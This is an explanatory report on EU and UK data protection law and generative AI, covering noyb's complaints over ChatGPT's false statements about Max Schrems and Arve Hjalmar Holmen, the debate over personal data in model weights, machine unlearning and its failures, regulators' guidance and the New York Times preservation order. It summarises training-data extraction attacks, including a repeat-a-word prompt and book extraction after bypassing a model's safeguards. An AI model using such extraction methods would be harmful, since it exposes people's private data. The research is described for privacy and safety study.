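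The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement. OpenAI then replied to Schrems's request for access to his data, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. The complaint went to Ireland, where a complaint-handling unit took it up in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It was still pending in December 2025.

The second complaint is much more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in December 2020, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children. The age gap between the two boys was also close to the real one, according to the complaint, noyb (2025). A neighbour who read the story would have had reason to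 think it was about Holmen.

Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked the authority to temporarily restrict the use of his data and suggested a fine.

noyb tried to keep the case out of Dublin. It named only OpenAI's American company as the respondent and argued that the Irish office, where it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly did sales and customer support and had no real say over the model. This did not work. Ireland now leads the case, and in late November 2026 noyb still listed it as pending, 20 months after filing.

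### Correcting a fact or blocking an answer

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate for the purposes for which they are processed. The right to rectification in Article 16, unlike the right to erasure, has no list of exceptions.

The reference to purposes gives OpenAI an argument, because it trains a model to produce language and does not keep a register of facts. A task force of the national authorities accepted part of this argument in 2024, as Chiara recounts, but thought that users would probably take ChatGPT's answers as accurate. The Garante stressed that OpenAI must therefore explain clearly that the answers rest on probabilities and may be wrong. noyb treats OpenAI's existing disclaimer as an admission that ChatGPT cannot meet the accuracy principle. A general warning does very little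 for the person an answer is about, although it helps the reader.

A bank can correct Ines's income by overwriting one field, but ChatGPT's model has no field for a date of birth. ChatGPT produces the date piece by piece from patterns spread across the model's weights, and may give a different wrong date the next time. OpenAI told the Garante in November 2023 that it corrects errors where possible, for instance by fine-tuning, and otherwise keeps the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. It had also trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people who are not public figures. Holmen is not a public figure, so this safeguard evidently does not always work.

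An output filter checks the text before the user sees it and withholds certain content. To block only Schrems's birth date, the filter would have to catch every wrong date, as well as answers that give his age or the year he turned 18. Blocking his name is more reliable, but it also removes true statements about him. If OpenAI blocked "Ines Moreau" at our customer's request, a novelist with the same name would also disappear from ChatGPT's answers, while a question that described our customer without naming her might still get past the filter.

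Filtering out a false date does not rectify it under Article 16, because the correct date never appears. A filter fits the accuracy principle better, since that principle allows a controller to erase inaccurate data instead of correcting them, as the Garante's conditions of April 2023 also did. But it is doubtful that hidden data count as erased while the model stays unchanged, and removing them from a trained model is a separate technical problem. Filtering may be closest to restriction of processing under Article 18 of the GDPR.

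A filter would still be a fairly good remedy for Holmen, who mainly needs ChatGPT to stop generating the story. The public loses nothing if ChatGPT can't answer questions about him. But a filter is a poor remedy for Schrems because it would block everything ChatGPT says about him to remove one wrong date, and people have a legitimate interest in reading about his work.

Web search can correct single facts. A chatbot can look up a birth date on a reliable page instead of relying on its weights, just as the shoe shop's chatbot fetches an order's status from a database. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story about Holmen since OpenAI added web search. But a chatbot that uses search can still confuse two people with the same name, and the original conversation still exists. OpenAI could delete that conversation from its logs without changing the model.

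### Is an invented statement personal data?

These rights apply only if the false statement is personal data. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen point out that the model generates such statements anew rather than copying them from faulty sources. In their view, whether the result is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

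The GDPR's definition of personal data supports a broad reading that includes false statements about a person. The EU Court of Justice held in its 2017 *Nowak* judgment that personal data includes opinions and assessments. The right to rectification would also make no sense if only true information qualified.

The right to correction has to have some limit, however. If Ines asks ChatGPT for a comic story in which her brother robs a bank, nobody learns anything about her brother, and a right to have the story corrected would be absurd. The test of appearance sensibly treats such a story as fiction. It treats the answer Holmen received as factual, because he asked who he was and got a date, a place and a prison sentence in the style of a news report.

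The test is harder to apply once text leaves the conversation. A user could request a realistic crime story about a neighbour and post it without the request, so that other readers may take it as fact. The user then seems more responsible than OpenAI, which provided the story in response to an open request for fiction.

OpenAI could also argue that a model does not contain a false statement just because it might produce one. On that view, the GDPR would apply to each answer as ChatGPT generates it, and OpenAI would have to prevent ChatGPT from repeating the statement but would not have to alter the model's weights. noyb has requested fine-tuning, which would alter them. If the Irish authority decides Holmen's complaint instead of settling it, it will have to say whether the accuracy principle requires changing the weights or only preventing repetition.

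## Removing a person's data from a trained language model

Suppose Ines's sister mentions in a public blog post about a charity run that Ines has multiple sclerosis. An AI laboratory copies the post along with billions of other web pages and trains a language model on them. When Ines asks the laboratory to erase her data, it can delete its stored copy of the post fairly quickly once it has found the copy. Changing the model is much harder, and the laboratory may argue that there is nothing to change because the model contains no information about her.

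### Do model weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took that position in July 2024 in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which begins its argument with how models process text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and gives each token a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of weights until the model is good at estimating which token comes next. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", but it has no entry for Mia Müller.

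The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. The authority points out that each of these refers to a particular person or something that person owns, whereas a token such as "ller" does not. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

Researchers had already made models reproduce training text by then. The HmbBfDI answered that a model's output can match its training data by coincidence, and that the Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. An attack on a model takes expertise, money and access to the original training data for comparison, and it may be an offence under German law.

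The argument about tokens would also imply that text files cannot contain personal data. A text file consists of codes for single letters, none of which reveals anything about Mia Müller, yet a file containing her medical history is clearly personal data. The authority rejects a related comparison with encryption because no key can restore the whole training set from a model. That is true, but one recoverable sentence is enough to harm Ines.

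Five months later the EDPB took a different view, in an opinion that Ireland's authority had requested. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model;
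- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A model that anyone can download needs stronger resistance to attacks than a model that only a firm's employees can use. The developer must supply evidence, such as records of how it filtered the training data and how the model resisted known attacks.

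Few general chatbots are likely to count as anonymous. The opinion rules out anonymity for any model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training, and users expect a general assistant to be able to tell them when a head of government was born. This does not settle Ines's case, because a model that contains personal data about a head of government may contain none about her.

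The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It argues that identifying a person from a model requires a particular prompt, and that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt depends on the application. On this view, a model inside a parcel-tracking chatbot might contain no personal data in practice, while the same weights in a general assistant would. This test is sensible for a company that runs a chatbot for one purpose, but it is hard to apply for a developer that supplies one model to thousands of firms and can't predict what all their customers will type.

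Hamburg's data protection authority may have dropped its view that models contain no personal data. According to two independent sources cited by the legal scholar Pesch (2025), it expressly did so at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

### What models reproduce

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced text from its training data, including real people's contact details. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in query fees. The Hamburg authority objected that such a sum leaves out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. But someone who wants to reach a stranger can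 check a phone number by calling it, without making that comparison.

Later models can reproduce much longer texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues gave four commercial chatbots the opening words of well-known books and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 per cent.

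A famous novel is an easy case because copies and quotations appear all over the internet. According to Nolte, Finck and Meding's *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), memorisation increases with model capacity, prompt length and repetition in the training data. A single blog post that mentions Ines's illness is therefore much less likely to be memorised than a politician's biography. But nobody can be sure without testing, and a failed attempt to extract the post shows only that those particular prompts did not work.

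Courts have disagreed in copyright cases about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they could reproduce. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's weights did not store copies of the pictures in its training set. Neither ruling concerned the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning is closer to the EDPB's view than to that of the Hamburg data protection authority.

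### What each view means for Article 17

| Position | Does the model contain data about Ines? | What she can ask the laboratory to erase |
|---|---|---|
| HmbBfDI in 2024 | No | The stored blog post, and chatbot inputs and outputs about her |
| VISCHER | Only where people are likely to enter a prompt that brings the data out | The same, plus the data in the model for those uses |
| EDPB | Possibly, unless the likelihood of obtaining them is insignificant | The same, plus the data in the model |

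Ines still needs one of the grounds in Article 17(1). If the laboratory trained on the post under legitimate interest, she can object and rely on ground (c). Because the post reveals her health, she can also argue that no Article 9 exception applied, so the laboratory used the data unlawfully, which is ground (d).

If Ines is right and the model contains her data, the laboratory must erase it even if that is technically difficult, but it may be able to do so without deleting the data outright. Austria's data protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company can comply with an erasure request by anonymising the data. Applied to a model, this would mean that the laboratory has to make it sufficiently unlikely that anyone could obtain her data, not prove that every trace has gone. This standard is close to the EDPB's test for anonymity.

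Whether a model contains personal data also matters to firms that use someone else's model. Hamburg's data protection authority considered that unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of using the model. The EDPB expects a firm that deploys a model containing personal data to assess, in as much detail as the risks require, whether the developer trained it unlawfully. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* notes that this check would take considerable effort. A firm can read the developer's documentation and look for decisions against the developer, but it can hardly inspect billions of web pages. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to operating it, even if the training was unlawful.

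### Retraining, in full or in parts

The most reliable method is to delete the blog post from the training set and train a new model, which cannot have memorised a text it never processed. If retraining cost €50 million and took three months, doing it for every request would be impractical, and the laboratory would struggle to meet the deadline in Article 12(3).

Retraining removes only what came from the deleted text. If a local newspaper also reported Ines's illness, the new model may still contain that information, so the laboratory has to find every page that mentions her. Retraining also would not reliably stop the model from producing an invented statement such as the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because no page in the training set contained it.

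Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a design that reduces the computation needed for retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into parts, called shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions to answer users. If the blog post is in shard 4, the developer deletes it and retrains only the model for that shard. The developer can also save copies of each model during training and restart from the last copy saved before training reached the post.

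With ten equal shards, handling Ines's request costs a tenth of full retraining, or €5 million. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If ten people each ask the developer to delete one randomly placed page, the chance that a particular shard contains none of those pages is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 0.35, so the requests affect 10 × (1 − 0.35) = 6.5 shards on average. Retraining these together costs about €32.5 million, compared with €50 million if the developer handles the ten requests one at a time. With 50 requests, the average rises to 9.95 shards, and retraining them costs almost as much as full retraining.

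The same arithmetic applies to one person who appears on ten pages. A shop that trains on its own customers' chats can avoid this by putting all of a customer's conversations in the same shard. That is much harder with web pages, because the developer often doesn't know which people a page mentions.

Sharding also suits large language models poorly because a model trained on a tenth of the text is weaker than one trained on all of it, and running ten full-size models for every reply takes about ten times as much computing. The method is more practical for a small adjustment to an existing model. If the shop rents a general model and trains ten small add-on modules on its own chats for a total of €10,000, retraining one module to delete a customer's chats costs about €1,000. This would not remove anything the laboratory had put into the underlying model.

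### Approximate unlearning

Unlearning aims for the result of retraining without the cost. Formally, it compares two random outcomes, because training the same model twice gives slightly different weights. Let U be the model after unlearning, and R a model retrained without Ines's data. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set W of possible models,

P(U ∈ W) ≤ e^ε × P(R ∈ W) + δ

and the same inequality holds with U and R exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce every possible model with the same probability, and nobody can tell from the model which method the developer used.

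The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on ε and δ. Suppose 2 per cent of retrained models would correctly predict Ines's illness. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the share after unlearning can be at most about 2.2 per cent. With ε = 3, it could be as high as 40 per cent, which would give her little protection. Mathematicians have proved such bounds for simple statistical models, but developers of large language models mostly rely on experiments.

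The usual procedure starts with a forget set, which here contains the blog post and perhaps some paraphrases. Each step of ordinary training changes the weights slightly to make the next token of a text more likely. For the forget set, the developer uses gradient ascent, which changes the weights in the opposite direction, so that the model becomes worse at predicting the sentence about Ines. At the same time, the developer continues ordinary training on a retain set of other texts to preserve the model's general abilities. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", or make the changes smaller as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

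This takes far less computing than full retraining, but the developer must keep or recreate the data about Ines until the procedure and its tests are finished.

Maini, Feng, Schwarzschild and colleagues built an early benchmark, *TOFU* (2024), around 200 invented authors. They trained models on 20 questions and answers about each author, tried to remove the information about up to 20 of them, and compared the results with models trained without that information. None of the baseline methods they tested removed it effectively.

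*MUSE* (2024), by Shi, Lee, Huang and colleagues, tested eight methods for removing data from models with seven billion parameters, using Harry Potter books and news articles. Most methods reduced word-for-word repetition and knowledge of the content to some degree, but with all but one, an outsider could still find strong statistical signs of which texts had been in the training set. If those texts came from a patient forum, such signs alone could reveal that someone is ill. The methods also often damaged general performance and worked poorly with repeated removal requests, a serious drawback for a company that receives new ones every week.

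### Does the forgotten text come back?

A model can stop giving an answer while the information remains in its weights. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They applied unlearning methods to models and then compressed the models by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware. Models treated with methods designed to preserve general ability retained on average 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83 per cent afterwards.

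To avoid damaging the model, the developer changes the weights very little, so rounding them often gives the same values as before unlearning. Larger changes survive rounding better but do more damage. Even without an attacker, a shop that downloads a model and compresses it to save money could unknowingly restore the sentence about Ines.

Deeb and Roger used a different test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They chose facts that do not help anyone guess one another, applied unlearning to all of them, and then retrained the model on some of them. The models recovered 88 per cent of their accuracy before unlearning on the other facts, which should not have happened if unlearning had removed them. The researchers also found that tests on facts added late in training, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from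 the main training run, such as those in Ines's blog post.

A more thorough method of unlearning requires more computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning, then partly scrambled the weights of a copy and trained that copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. Because the copy learned only from answers that no longer contained the unwanted material, much less of it survived. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. At that rate, a €50 million retraining bill would fall to between €30 million and €40 million, which is still too expensive for individual erasure requests.

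These results matter most for models that people can download. Someone who only types questions into a hosted chatbot cannot compress its weights, and the laboratory can forbid or monitor retraining. Unlearning may therefore be good enough while a model is hosted, but not after the laboratory publishes its weights.

Developers can also reduce memorisation during training. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, entirely with differential privacy. Google detected no memorisation, but the model performed roughly like ordinary models from five years earlier. The protection also applies to each passage of text separately, so the model can still learn a fact about someone that recurs in thousands of passages.

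Output filters leave the model's weights unchanged, so they don't damage its general ability. They are inexpensive and can take effect within hours, but the laboratory has to keep a list of the names or facts to block, so it still holds data about Ines. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the filter. The EDPB's opinion therefore requires regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as access through a chat window.

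### Scraped data and the EDPB's draft guidelines

The most specific EU text on data like the sister's blog post is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). They cover private companies that scrape web pages to train generative AI, or that obtain data sets others have scraped. The EDPB adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026, and its consultation page lists 30 October as the last day for comments. White reports the same deadline for a companion draft on anonymisation in *EDPB discusses draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*. Both drafts may still change.

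The draft acknowledges that people struggle to exercise their rights over scraped data and that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology. Much of the protection it proposes therefore applies before training. A developer can set up an opt-out list on which people identify themselves on particular websites, even before it collects any data. It can also offer a right to object in advance that goes beyond what the GDPR requires. The developer should publish its sources as far as possible, preferably as a searchable list of addresses with collection dates. Ines could then check the list for her sister's blog, but she would need to know about the developer first.

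The draft also applies Article 11 to scraped data. This article exempts controllers that cannot identify the person making a request from fulfilling the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure. Ines can overcome the exemption by supplying the address of the blog post and the sentence about her. Article 11 does not remove the right to object in the same way, because that right is in Article 21.

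Her illness brings in the special categories. The EDPB borrows here from the EU Court of Justice's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others*, which applied the ban on using sensitive data to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer may benefit from the same approach if its processing resembles a search engine's, it collects sensitive data only incidentally, and it cannot readily tell beforehand whether such data are present. It must then take measures at every stage:

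- Before collection, it defines precise criteria and filters out sensitive data and unsuitable websites.
- After collection, it deletes sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, including when someone's request plausibly indicates that the data are sensitive.
- During development, it tests the model against privacy attacks and adds output filters.
- After release, it monitors the outputs and immediately blocks any sensitive data that appear, for instance with a stronger filter or by restricting certain prompts.

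Ines's request would probably be plausible enough, because the sentence names her illness. The laboratory would have to delete the post from its data set and, if the chatbot mentioned her illness, stop it from doing so again. The draft adds that developers should consider unlearning in the longer term. If future methods can guarantee deletion, they may become an alternative to output filters or retraining.

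Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises the comparison between language models and search engines. The firm argues that the Court allowed flexibility because a search engine can remove a result for one person, on request and in a way that person can check, and that a model offers nothing comparable. It also argues that filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data stay in the weights, and that the draft in effect rewards developers for documenting their efforts.

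The criticism of the comparison is persuasive. The claim about filters goes too far for hosted chatbots, since Ines mainly fears that an employer or acquaintance will read about her illness, and a working filter makes this less likely. The firm is right about downloadable models, because the filter does not come with the weights.

### What regulators accept instead of retraining

The UK regulator, the ICO, published the results of a consultation on generative AI in December 2024. Developers called retraining impractical and preferred output filters, while civil society groups wanted retraining, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. Slaughter and May's *ICO gen AI consultation response* reports that the regulator had received no verifiable evidence of practical ways to handle people's requests and wanted developers to build in such methods from the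 outset.

The ICO returned to the subject on 8 October 2026, after two years of scrutiny. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that ten developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, have made or promised changes such as clearer information and better ways to exercise data rights. The regulator considers that current training practices still make it hard to comply with UK data protection law, and is raising this with the government. Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the regulator accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model is still an unsolved problem. For now, this means developers are not ordered to carry out a removal they can't yet perform, but it gives Ines no remedy in the model itself. Jameson finds in *Mind the gap* that the UK and EU positions broadly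 agree but differ in practical detail.

France's CNIL has given developers the clearest order of steps. Its recommendations of February 2025 favour retraining the model if the developer still has the training data and the effort is proportionate. The developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests in one run. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters that the developer can show to be effective and robust. It prefers filters that apply general rules against producing personal data over those that blacklist the people who have complained. It also allows flexible deadlines and accepts that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request.

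The EDPB is less explicit about cost. Its opinion leaves the remedy to national authorities, which must choose measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate. Its draft guidelines present filters as the immediate response to sensitive data in a chatbot's answers. Neither text gives a figure or formula for when retraining becomes disproportionate, so a laboratory that refuses to retrain for Ines cannot be certain a regulator will agree.

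Periodic retraining is practical because large laboratories replace their models often. Leaving the blog post out of the next training set adds almost nothing to the cost of a run they would pay for anyway. OpenAI similarly agreed to filter the Dutch complainant's data out of future training. A filter on the old model's output could protect Ines until the new model is ready. The laboratory would also have to avoid training the new model on the old one's answers, which could pass on memorised data. Eventually it would have to delete the old weights, though it can't delete copies that other people have downloaded.

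## Deleting chat histories: the European audit and the US order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Personal data is much easier to delete from a conversation log than from a trained model. Each chat has a number and usually belongs to an account, so a firm can find Ines's conversation and delete it. The firm must still recognise her request, decide whether an exception applies and delete every copy. Europe's data protection authorities spent much of 2025 checking how well organisations handle erasure requests. For several months of that year, a court in New York required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

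### The 2025 audit of the right to erasure

The EDPB chose erasure for its yearly joint inquiry because people often use this right and often complain about it. In Luxembourg and the Netherlands, erasure accounts for about 19 per cent of complaints to the authorities. From March 2025, 32 authorities sent organisations a common questionnaire, and 764 controllers answered, according to the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Nine authorities used the questionnaire in formal investigations, and the other 23 began by gathering facts.

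Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance "average", and a few rated it high. Most controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70 per cent received fewer than ten a year.

Seventeen authorities found controllers with no procedure for erasure requests, or with an incomplete or outdated one. Employees then have to improvise, so two customers with the same request may get different answers. Some controllers did not know which data a request covered, and one assumed that emails never counted. Others confused erasure with closing an account. They let people delete a profile or an app but kept the account, and possibly other data, in their internal systems. Chatbot users could easily make the same mistake, because removing an app from a phone does not delete the logs on the firm's servers.

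Thirteen authorities criticised the information controllers gave. Some controllers did not mention the right to erasure or did not explain how to use it. Others refused requests without giving reasons or took extra time without telling the person.

More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions in Article 17(3). Some controllers applied an exception without looking at the individual case. Some refused requests by citing a legitimate interest, which is not one of the five exceptions. However, the authorities that investigated formally found most refusals justified.

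Small controllers in particular had trouble setting retention periods. One kept all its data for the longest period that applied to any of it. If the shoe shop had to keep invoices for ten years and kept its chats just as long, it would eventually hold 3.65 million conversations instead of 30,000.

### Backups and anonymised chats

Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for them and relied on newer backups to overwrite the old ones. Many excluded backups from erasure requests without explaining why. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, since a firm hit by ransomware needs an intact copy. It expects such a firm to reapply erasure requests, as far as possible, to any system it restores. The shoe shop can do this with its list of deleted conversations.

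It is less clear how long a firm may wait for a backup to expire. Suppose Ines asks the shoe shop to erase her data on 1 March, and the shop clears its live log on 3 March. The shop keeps each backup for 35 days, so a copy from the night of 2 March lasts until 6 April. The shop has a month to reply to her, but it must also erase the data without undue delay. The EDPB says only that it may issue guidance on what this means for backups. Waiting 35 days seems defensible if nobody uses the backup in the meantime, but two years would be hard to justify.

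Some controllers overwrite the person's data in the backup with random characters. The shop could also encrypt each customer's chats with a separate key and destroy the key on request, which would make the copies in old backups unreadable. It would have to keep the keys out of those backups, or restoring one would also restore the destroyed key.

Many controllers anonymise data instead of deleting them, often because they want to keep statistics. Several authorities found that some of these controllers had only pseudonymised the data or masked part of a record, which does not satisfy the GDPR. Some medium-sized controllers anonymised data well, while some large ones used weak masking.

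Chat logs are especially hard to anonymise because the remaining text may still identify Ines, as with masking. The shop would be safer deleting the text and keeping only its monthly counts by topic.

### Limits of the questionnaire, and practices worth copying

Most of these findings are based on controllers' own reports, although some authorities also asked for internal documents. The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and fewer than one in ten answered. Four authorities that wrote to very large numbers of organisations got response rates between 0.6 and 14 per cent. The EDPB suggests several reasons for the low response, including fear of an investigation and the lack of any procedure to report on. The organisations that handle erasure worst may therefore be missing from the results.

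The respondents also do not represent European business as a whole. Each authority chose its own targets. Denmark's picked online casinos, while the Estonian and Greek authorities picked retailers with loyalty programmes. Of the 764 answers, 431 came from public bodies. The "average" rating is therefore weak evidence about companies that run chatbots, and the EDPB's main report has no findings on AI systems. The only chatbot it mentions is one that Spain's authority runs to answer people's questions about their data rights.

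Some of the good practices it lists would suit a chatbot provider:

- a table that matches each type of data with its legal basis and retention period;
- software that automatically records proof of each deletion;
- invented erasure requests that test whether employees follow the procedure;
- a confirmation of receipt that gives the expected response time;
- regular reports to management on the share of requests answered within a month.

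The invented requests are probably the most useful of these for a small firm, because a firm that has never received a real request can't otherwise know whether its procedure works.

Penalties for ignoring removal requests can be low. The Dutch authority had earlier fined a company €6,000 for ignoring them and having no way to handle them.

### A conversation deleted in May 2025

Suppose Ines asked ChatGPT about the side effects of a multiple sclerosis drug on 20 May 2025 and deleted the chat that evening. It would have disappeared from her account at once, and under its usual policy OpenAI would have removed it from its systems within 30 days, by 19 June, unless the company had to keep the chat for legal or security reasons.

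One week earlier, however, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the logs as evidence. She had refused a similar request in January. Her May order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* (2025), records that OpenAI had objected to that request on the grounds that privacy laws around the world give people deletion rights.

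She changed course in May for two reasons, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times accuses OpenAI of destruction of output log data* (2025). OpenAI had still not said whether it would keep deleted chats without a court order, and the publishers' latest letter suggested that users were deleting a significant number of chats.

The order applied to users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, wherever they lived. It also applied to businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, unless they had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, were exempt.

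The US order would have affected the shoe shop if it had rented its model from OpenAI on ordinary terms. The shop told customers in its notice that it deleted chats after 30 days. That would still have been true of the shop's own log, but OpenAI would have had to keep its copy.

OpenAI held the data in a separate, secure system. Only a small legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. At a hearing on 27 May, the judge said repeatedly that the data would not become public and that the order was not permanent, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

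OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. The judge approved the parties' agreement on this on 9 October, in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of the chats it had already saved, but not those from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland or the UK. By then, Ines's chat would have been in storage for 142 days, nearly five times the usual maximum. The order allowed OpenAI to delete it but did not require it to, so the duty to delete had to come from the GDPR and OpenAI's own policy.

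The release depends on where a request came from, not where the user lives. OpenAI would have had to keep Ines's question if she had typed it on holiday in New York, but it could delete a chat that an American tourist sent from Paris.

There is also an exception for accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had named, including two with Spanish addresses. OpenAI must keep these accounts' chats, including new ones, wherever they come from.

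When Lightcap updated his statement in October 2025, OpenAI still stored everyone else's chats from April to September of that year. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted then were still within their 30 days when the order came. The October order sets no end date for keeping these chats. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the lawsuit without a trial.

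In a separate dispute, the publishers wanted to read 20 million chats. OpenAI drew them at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample therefore cannot include conversations from May 2025.

### What OpenAI and the publishers argued

The publishers wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users. They suspected that users who get around a paywall this way are more likely than others to delete the conversation. If so, the chats OpenAI normally keeps would underrepresent this use.

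OpenAI (2025) called this pure speculation in a brief of 23 May. It compared the order to forbidding all Gmail users to delete emails because a few might contain a copied article. It said full compliance would take months of engineering work and complicate its efforts to follow privacy laws in other countries. It added that the Times was an OpenAI customer whose contract stopped OpenAI from storing some of the newspaper's chats.

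According to MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*, the publishers replied that this burden could hardly be serious for a company that already kept tens of billions of conversations. They also said OpenAI did not dispute that it had destroyed many logs that could have been evidence.

The publishers estimated that 0.006 per cent of the conversations might be relevant, a figure both sides could use. OpenAI thought even this was too high and stressed that the other 99.994 per cent had nothing to do with the case. But the company put the number of stored conversations at more than 60 billion, so the publishers' estimate would still mean more than 3.6 million conversations that might be evidence.

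District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that nothing supported this inference and that the court had disregarded the privacy of millions of people.

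The inference is reasonable for some users but a poor reason to keep everyone's chats, since people also delete chats that mention an illness or a divorce. The publishers did face a difficulty, because nobody can show what was in a conversation that no longer exists. To help find out what deleted chats contain, OpenAI had offered two anonymised random samples for experts to compare, one of the chats it normally kept and one that also included chats it would otherwise have deleted. It also offered to preserve the chats of particular accounts if the publishers had evidence against them. The publishers turned down these proposals, which would have answered the question with far less data.

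In July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, and asked the court to penalise the company, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They relied partly on an employee's testimony (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's brief of May 2025 had called a full search technically infeasible. If the accusation is true, OpenAI might have been able to pick out the relevant chats and delete the rest, which would make it partly responsible for the mass storage it opposed.

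### Can an American court order override Article 17?

When Ines deleted her chat, OpenAI no longer needed it to answer her, so she could rely on Article 17(1)(a). OpenAI could then have refused her request only under one of the exceptions in Article 17(3).

Campbell, writing for an American law review's blog, sees a direct conflict between the order and the GDPR. She argues that Article 5 barred OpenAI from keeping European users' data longer than necessary and that Article 17 required the company to delete them. But she does not discuss the exceptions, two of which might apply.

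OpenAI cannot rely on exception (b), for legal obligations, because its wording clearly limits it to obligations under EU or member state law. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) take a similar position on legal bases: a request from a foreign authority is not in itself a legal basis for using personal data. The guidelines do not fit the case exactly, because they concern foreign authorities that ask firms in the EU to hand over data, whereas the New York court ordered an American company to store it.

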